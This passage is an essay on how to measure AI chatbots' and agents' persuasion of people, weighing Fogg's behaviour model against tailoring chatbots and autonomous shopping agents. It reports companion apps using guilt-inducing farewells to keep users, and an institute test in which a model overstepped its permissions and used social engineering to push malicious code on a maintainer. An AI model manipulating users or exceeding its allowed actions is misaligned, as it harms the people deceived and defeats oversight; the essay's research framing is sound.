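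The same anger could later drive users away from the app. In the final experiment, the tactics increased people's sense of being manipulated, their intention to leave the app and their willingness to criticise it to others. Coercive or needy language had the worst results. These messages would look like a success for the company in a trial that stopped a few minutes after the goodbye, but an eight-week trial might show that people used the app less. The stated intention to leave is weak evidence for this, since people often stay with products they complain about.

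Some longer studies suggest that people can keep returning to a companion without enjoying it. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) described longitudinal research from the UK AI Security Institute in which people sought more AI companionship while liking it less. Fogg's model can accommodate this, because a routine behaviour is easy and needs little pleasure to keep it going. The research also found that companions that acted moderately keen on a relationship produced the strongest attachment, which the model wouldn't have predicted.

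### What usage logs leave out

A company that runs a companion app could use its logs to count every farewell, reply and extra minute without recruiting anyone. Logs record behaviour directly and include people who would never join a study. The company could see how often a topic comes up, how often a chatbot uses a given tactic and what users type next, but not what those users would have done if the chatbot had replied differently.

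In an app's logs, people who get a guilt-inducing farewell might stay four minutes longer than people who get a plain one. But if the app sends such farewells mostly to its most enthusiastic users, they might have stayed longer anyway. Comparing each user's own conversations removes some of these differences but not all, because the same person may be lonelier on the evenings when the companion sends a guilt-inducing farewell. The company could find out whether the farewell makes people stay by randomly choosing which one to send, and it already has the software to do so.

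Logs also don't record what people do away from the app. Zhao and colleagues studied 625 active ChatGPT users, 84.4% of whom said they used it most often for productivity. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, those who abstained for two weeks became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI.

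Participants said that during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. In Fogg's terms, the chatbot made it so easy to get an answer alone that people lost an everyday trigger for contacting someone, which is also a form of steering. This effect wouldn't appear in the chatbot's log, which might contain a question about a leaking tap and a competent answer, but no sign that the user would otherwise have rung a neighbour.

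The evidence for the effect on loneliness is modest. If abstaining made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the immediate one about 3% of the time. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who give something up for a fortnight may expect to feel better. The increase in time spent with others is harder to attribute to expectations, though it may partly reflect having set out to change a habit. Still, the experiment includes a group that shows what people do with less AI, which even a perfect log lacks.

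### Reported cases

News reports and companies' investigations have the same limitation as logs, and they also tend to include only the cases somebody noticed. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of extremists using it to expand recruitment. The institute acknowledges that such examples don't show how effective AI influence is.

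It adds one case from its own testing. In the summer of 2026, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what it was allowed to do and used social engineering, meaning deception or pressure aimed at a person, to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Maintainers routinely read proposals from strangers, so the model didn't face the campaign chatbot's problem of getting a reply. The request was also for one specific act that the maintainer could perform quickly. A single incident can't provide a success rate, but researchers could estimate one by recruiting maintainers who agree in advance to occasional tests. They could send these maintainers the same harmless but flawed code with either a plain description or a persuasive message, and compare how often each is accepted.

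## Where the model breaks down when a chatbot tailors its persuasion

A chatbot could write a different persuasive message to each maintainer, drawing on their past comments and on how they answered its first attempt, although sending everyone the same message would make a cleaner experiment. Fogg wrote for designers who choose an act, compose a trigger and send it to thousands of people. Those designers could safely make five assumptions that are doubtful for a chatbot that tailors its persuasion. Some belong to the model itself and others only to the usual way of applying it, so Fogg's own statements sometimes provide a good reply to these doubts.

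### A target behaviour fixed in advance

*Creating persuasive technologies* (Fogg, 2009) gives designers eight steps, beginning with defining the goal of the persuasion. Designers using Fogg's Behavior Wizard, described in the Stanford Behavior Design Lab's *The Fogg Behavior Grid*, also start with the target behaviour, which they classify as one of 15 types before they consider triggers.

A chatbot can change the target behaviour during a conversation. Suppose a campaigner instructs one to win support for a disarmament group. The chatbot asks a user to sign a petition, but the user doesn't want to give an email address, so it asks them to send the link to a friend instead. This follows Fogg's advice to make the behaviour smaller, but sending a link is a different behaviour from signing. An experiment that counts only signatures would record a failure even if the user sent the link.

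The best reply is that researchers can list the acts beforehand and apply the model to each one. This works well on a petition site, where the chatbot can ask for only a few things. It works less well for a general assistant. Someone who asks about a cold bedroom might buy thicker curtains, replace the boiler or complain to the landlord, and a researcher may not have thought of all three. Testing several acts also raises the risk of a false positive, from 5% with one outcome to 14% with three independent ones.

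Fogg also expects one behaviour to lead to others. *Fogg Behavior Model* describes how someone who responds to a trigger to walk for ten minutes a day may then buy walking shoes without any further external trigger. This makes the model more flexible, but counting only the target behaviour can miss some of the steering. In this example, the count would leave out the shoe purchase, which the walker might not have made otherwise.

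### One trigger for everybody

A researcher can measure the effect of a reminder email by sending the same email to 5,000 people. A chatbot might tailor its trigger to each user, mentioning a grandfather's submarine to one and a hospital's emergency plans to another, so 5,000 conversations could produce 5,000 different triggers, each tried only once.

Maalouly, Rossi and Rossi (2026), in *Toward personalized persuasive social robots for behavior change in healthcare*, say that most persuasive health technologies since the early 2000s have treated all users alike. Fogg's theory doesn't require this. He holds that ease varies by person and moment, and advises designers to choose the type of trigger that fits the user's motivation and ability. A chatbot that reassures hesitant users and just gives keen ones the link follows this advice.

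A defender of the model can define a trigger by its function, so that a trigger for signing is any message that tells the user to sign now. This keeps the model intact but makes the results harder to reuse, because the experiment estimates the average effect of whatever requests one chatbot wrote to one set of people. A good result would be a reason to use that chatbot, but it wouldn't show which message to reuse.

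### A trigger that a designer chose

Fogg says the intent behind persuasive technology comes from people, and in his Facebook example someone had to decide on the green button. A chatbot's operator decides much less. In the second petition experiment, one of the eight strategies was to let the chatbot choose among the other seven.

In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-3.5 even more freedom. They told it to play a robot that persuades people and had it talk to a fictional patient who was refusing physiotherapy. They didn't prescribe any techniques because they wanted to see which ones it would use. They suggest that prescribing techniques could make a chatbot less persuasive than letting it adapt.

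Fogg's model applies even when nobody designed the trigger. Fogg counts walking through the kitchen as a trigger for opening the fridge, though nobody put the kitchen there for that purpose. Similarly, a request that no human wrote can work for the same reasons as one that a design team planned carefully.

The model becomes less useful to designers. Someone who thinks a facilitator would work better than a spark can rewrite an email, but a chatbot's operator can only change the instruction, run more conversations and check whether the requests have changed as intended. Rapid trials and measured outcomes, which are also among Fogg's eight steps, remain useful because they can show that a new instruction gets more signatures, even if nobody can identify the sentence that made the difference.

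### Motivation and ability measured apart from the trigger

With a fixed email, a survey could measure motivation and ability a minute before the email arrives. But a chatbot's tailored request often includes reasons to act. "Your grandfather knew what these weapons do, so shall I open the form?" may raise motivation and ask for the act in one sentence. A rating just before the request misses any increase, and one afterwards may reflect the user's decision to sign.

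Fogg's model allows for messages that themselves raise motivation, which he calls sparks, as long as the threshold is applied after the person has taken in the message. This is coherent, but it weakens the test. If someone with low motivation does what the chatbot asks, a defender of the model can say that the request raised their motivation just enough, and no rating taken before the request could contradict that.

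The energy study avoids the problem by taking the ratings first and then inserting the same request for everyone. This is the right design for testing the model, but the study's chatbot is less flexible than the ones people use.

Repeated requests make measurement harder still. A user who answers the first request with "maybe later" gives some evidence of motivation, but the request partly caused that answer, and the answer influences the next request. Researchers could have coders read each transcript only up to a given turn and then estimate the user's motivation and ability, without interrupting the conversation. The coders would often struggle to tell low motivation from low ability, because bored users and hurried users both type short replies.

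### A user who performs the act

Some AI systems can now carry out the act as well as suggest it. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes Dots, agents within ChatGPT that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user has connected. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), its rival agent can fill in forms, negotiate for the user and make unprompted suggestions based on details the user mentioned only once. An agent that starts the conversation doesn't have to wait for a subject to come up, as Kalla's covert chatbot did.

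In Fogg's terms, a shopping agent removes most of the time and mental effort from buying, so even weak motivation might be enough. Meta and OpenAI both still ask the user to approve a purchase. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Muse needs separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, adds that users review the items and the total, choose a card, and confirm with a face or fingerprint scan.

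The best defense of the model is that it still applies when an agent prepares an order and asks the person to approve it. Approving an order is a specific, observable act, and the agent's request is its trigger. The model predicts that people will approve things they wouldn't have bothered to order themselves. To test this, an agent could recommend the same coffee to everyone in the same words, then randomly either prepare the order for approval or give a link to the shop. If 20% of the first group and 8% of the second bought the coffee, preparing the order would have raised the purchase rate by 12 percentage points. Most of the effect would probably come from ability, because approving an order is easier than placing one, although a ready-made order might also look like a stronger recommendation.

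However, the user gives approval only after the agent has made a series of choices. GeekRadar points out that an order for the wrong size of shoe can show a plausible price. The user may also have seen only three pairs, which the agent selected from several hundred. As with the shopping assistants that had hidden aims, this selection may matter more than the final request, and Fogg's model doesn't cover the selection.

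The model fits worst when the agent acts without asking. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users set goals for their agents and define what the agents may do on their own. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, an agent can keep working between conversations. Suppose a user gives her agent permission in October to unsubscribe her from mailing lists she doesn't read. In December, while she is asleep, it cancels a charity's newsletter. She had motivation and ability in October, but in December no trigger reached her and she did nothing.

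The model may well explain why she gave the agent permission, which a defender could call the target behaviour. But it doesn't explain why the agent cancelled the charity's newsletter and kept a clothing shop's, because hope, fear and the effort of filling in a form don't help explain how software sorts emails. Steele reports that OpenAI wants agents to eventually have more control over purchases, which may widen this gap.

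A study of how agents steer people has to count what the agents do in users' names as well as what users do themselves. Researchers could randomly assign people to different agents and compare the orders, emails and cancellations on their accounts after a month. They could then give each person a full list of these actions and ask which ones they would undo. Meta says that Muse keeps a complete record of its actions, which would make the list easier to produce.

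### A chatbot as a rule for choosing replies

In an experiment with a tailoring chatbot, the messages vary from person to person, but the system that produces them can stay the same. One way to describe that system is as a rule:

*next reply = rule(instruction, user data, conversation so far, chance)*

The user data could be a profile, saved memories or the contents of an inbox. Chance is included because language models usually sample each word from several likely ones, so the same inputs can lead to different replies.

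Researchers can randomly assign people to two such rules, such as a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one, and compare the outcomes. This is a sound test of each rule as a whole, but not of any one technique, because if the persuasive chatbot flatters some users and frightens others, which technique each person gets depends partly on what they typed.

### When more requests go with fewer signatures

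An analysis of individual requests can be badly wrong. In an invented example, a petition chatbot talks to 1,000 reluctant users and 1,000 willing ones, and repeats its request when a user hesitates.

| Users | Requests each user gets | Sign | Would sign after one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 3 | 10% | 4% |
| Willing | 1 | 40% | 40% |

In the transcripts, 40% of people who got one request signed, but only 10% of those who got three did. The extra requests raised signing by 6 percentage points among the people who got them, but an analyst who had only the transcripts might conclude that they reduced it by 30. An operator who removed the extra requests because of this analysis would lose 60 signatures. A regulator might decide that nagging doesn't work and so isn't worth restricting.

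This is confounding, which occurs when something affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Here, reluctance leads to both more requests and fewer signatures. The usual remedy is to compare equally reluctant people who got different numbers of requests, but every reluctant user in the example got three.

If the chatbot had stopped after one request to some reluctant users, the comparison would be possible but could still mislead. The chatbot might have persisted with people who typed "maybe later" and stopped with those who typed "no, thanks". If the researchers classed both groups as reluctant, the people who got three requests would have been more willing to sign from the start, and the extra requests would look more effective than they were.

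Adjusting for what people type during the conversation can also introduce an error. If the chatbot's first request makes some uninterested users curious, comparing only people who were equally curious afterwards would leave that change out of the estimate of the request's effect.

Randomising the whole rule avoids these errors but measures something different, the rule's effect on a particular mix of users. The persistent chatbot gets 500 signatures from the 2,000 users, or 25%. A chatbot that always stopped after one request would get 440, or 22%, so persistence adds 3 points. If 80% of the users had been reluctant, the rates would have been 16% and 11.2%, a difference of 4.8 points. The difference between the same two chatbots can therefore vary from one website to another, even if each type of user responds the same way on every site.

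### How much does personal data add?

These problems would matter less if tailoring hardly changed a chatbot's effect, because researchers could treat requests to different people as roughly interchangeable. Trials comparing chatbots with and without access to personal data have produced different results.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated online with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants moved towards its position were about 81% higher than with a human opponent. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage over people was not statistically significant.

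Showing that the personal data made a difference requires comparing GPT-4 with the data directly to GPT-4 without it. A significant result in one comparison and a non-significant result in another don't show that the two effects differ, since both estimates are uncertain.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the large set of British experiments, compared chatbots with and without personal data. On average, personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in attitudes. Training the models to persuade and instructing them to give more information had larger effects. These experiments are better evidence about what a profile adds, because the comparison is direct and the samples were far larger.

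Comparing chatbots with and without a profile gives weaker evidence about tailoring as a whole, because the chatbots without one could still respond to everything people typed, so both groups got tailored replies. Salvi and colleagues' debates had a timed opening, rebuttal and conclusion, which gave opponents fewer chances to learn about each other, so a profile may have helped more there.

Both studies also measured opinions. The petition experiments found that effects on attitudes were a poor guide to effects on signing, so it is still unclear whether personal data helps a chatbot get people to act. In Fogg's account of ability, simplicity depends on a person's scarcest resource at that moment. If so, someone's age and politics would be of little use to a chatbot, but the fact that they have a free half-hour at four o'clock might be very useful. An agent with access to their calendar could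 find this out, but neither study tested anything like it.

In the physiotherapy study, Vonschallen and colleagues fixed the lines of a fictional patient, an elderly person who kept refusing, and let ChatGPT write the replies. Most experiments on persuasive machines fix the machine's messages and observe how people respond. The study produced 14 conversations, each with a different combination of information in ChatGPT's instruction. The instruction could include the patient's age (85), former job as an administrative assistant, the time of day, the benefits of physiotherapy, or a description of the robot as expressive or assertive.

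Twenty-seven observers then rated a selection of the conversations. They found the robot more persuasive when its instruction described it as expressive and assertive, and when the instruction included the patient's age and former job. Adding the time of day or the benefits of physiotherapy made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned about the benefits in training.

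The result for age and occupation may have a cause other than a better fit with the patient. In the statistical analysis, the robot's perceived assertiveness and expressiveness accounted for the link between personal information and persuasiveness. Perhaps the extra facts made the model's writing livelier. Giving the model the wrong age and job would help to test this. If observers who didn't know the facts were wrong found the conversation just as persuasive, a better fit couldn't explain the result.

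A more basic limit is that nobody in the study had to attend physiotherapy. Observers judged whether a robot seemed persuasive to a fictional patient with fixed lines. The study also used only one conversation for each combination of information. A language model can answer the same instruction differently each time, so some of the differences may be due to chance variation in its replies.

### The Knowledge-based Persuasion Model

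The physiotherapy study applies the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model, which Vonschallen and colleagues proposed for chatbots and robots that generate their own messages. In this model, what the system knows shapes its persuasive behaviour, which then shapes the user's attitudes and actions.

The model divides knowledge into three types. *Self-knowledge* covers the system's role, personality and abilities. *User-knowledge* covers the information the system has about the person, whether from beforehand or from the conversation. *Context-knowledge* covers the rest of the situation, including the topic, the setting and persuasive techniques. The persuasive behaviour consists of what the system says and how it says it.

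These types match the inputs to the rule for choosing replies quite well. The model also separates knowledge a system acquired in training from knowledge someone supplies for the occasion, such as an instruction. This matters for experiments because a researcher can remove a paragraph about physiotherapy from an instruction but can't easily remove a language model's trained knowledge of physiotherapy.

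Vonschallen and colleagues' model is a better starting point than Fogg's for designing chatbot experiments, because it focuses on something researchers can control and vary. But its central claim is nearly true by definition. They define a system's knowledge as information that it uses to generate its behaviour, so it would be odd if that information had no influence on the behaviour. The model leaves the interesting questions, which pieces of information matter and how much, to experiments.

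It also has no equivalent of the activation threshold, so it doesn't explain why a user who agrees with every argument might still not sign, or why the same request might succeed an hour later. Fogg's model covers this part of the process. Researchers could use the two together by randomising what information the chatbot has, measuring users' motivation and ability before a request, and recording who acts.

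### Repairs and what they cost

Researchers can measure the effect of a request within a tailored conversation by randomising individual turns. Whenever the chatbot is about to ask for a signature, the software randomly keeps the request in the reply or removes it. Mobile health researchers use a similar method, the micro-randomised trial, to test notifications.

If the software inserted requests at random points, some would arrive just after a user had mentioned a bereavement, and the experiment would underestimate the effect of a chatbot that chooses its moments well. Letting the chatbot propose each moment and then randomising whether it makes the request keeps that part of the tailoring. This design measures the average effect of requests at the moments this chatbot would pick, which may not apply to a chatbot that picks different ones.

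Researchers also have to decide how often to let the chatbot make its request. A low probability keeps the chatbot from becoming tiresome but reduces precision. With a 20% chance of a request, an experiment needs about 56% more turns to estimate the effect as precisely as it would with a 50% chance. An early request can also change how people respond to a later one, so the effect of the second request depends partly on how often the chatbot made the first.

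In the invented petition example, turn-level randomisation needs far fewer people than a comparison of whole chatbots. If the researchers identified the reluctant users beforehand and randomised whether the chatbot could repeat its request, they would need about 280 people in each group to detect the rise from 4% to 10%. To detect the difference between the two whole chatbots, 22% against 25%, they would need about 3,100 in each group. Half of those people are willing users who never get a second request, so they add random error but no information about persistence.

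Comparing whole systems is still the right choice for someone who wants to know how much a chatbot steers people. The comparison includes every way the chatbot adapts, and it doesn't require deciding what counts as a request. But it does little to explain the result. If the new version of a chatbot gets more signatures than the old one, the reason may be that it is friendlier, better informed or quicker to offer the form.

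Researchers can measure what user data adds by withholding it from some chatbots at random, but users reveal much of it themselves. A chatbot without a profile can learn about the grandfather as soon as the user mentions him. Hiding the user's earlier messages from the chatbot would prevent this, but users would notice how much it forgot. Researchers could instead give some chatbots another participant's profile, as in the suggested test with the wrong age and job. This separates the effect of details that fit the user from the effect of mentioning personal details at all. But a chatbot that mentions a daughter to a childless man will do worse than one with no profile, so the comparison should also include a group without any personal data.

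Maalouly and colleagues propose a framework that could be used to test Fogg's advice about matching triggers to people. In it, a theory of behaviour sets the goal of the conversation, a model of the user shapes the strategy, and the language model writes the words. Their examples of suitable theories don't include Fogg's, but it could be used in the same way. Before each request, the chatbot would record whether the user seemed to lack motivation or ability. The software would then randomly assign the chatbot to address either the recorded problem or the other one. If Fogg is right, requests that match the problem should succeed more often.

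A failure would be hard to interpret, because the chatbot's diagnosis might be wrong or might have little to do with the reply it writes. Comparing the diagnoses with users' own ratings would help show whether they are accurate, and having coders read the replies would help show whether the replies reflect the diagnoses. Deliberately mismatched requests would also annoy some participants, as Fogg warns.

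Finally, these results apply to a particular version of a chatbot. OpenAI launched Dots in late September 2026. Forlini reports that in November OpenAI began sending different tasks to different models, starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, and that it released two more models later that month. An eight-week experiment that began at the launch could have ended with different models writing the replies. Researchers should record which model wrote each reply. Comparing the models afterwards would still raise the confounding problem again, because OpenAI assigns tasks to them by difficulty and cost, not at random.

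Repeating a full trial after every update would be too expensive for most university teams. A company could test each update more cheaply by keeping a small random group of consenting users on a version that doesn't use personal data and comparing them with everyone else. OpenAI puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, so one in 10,000 would be 120,000 people. That is enough to detect small differences in behavior, but outside researchers would need the company's cooperation to check the result.
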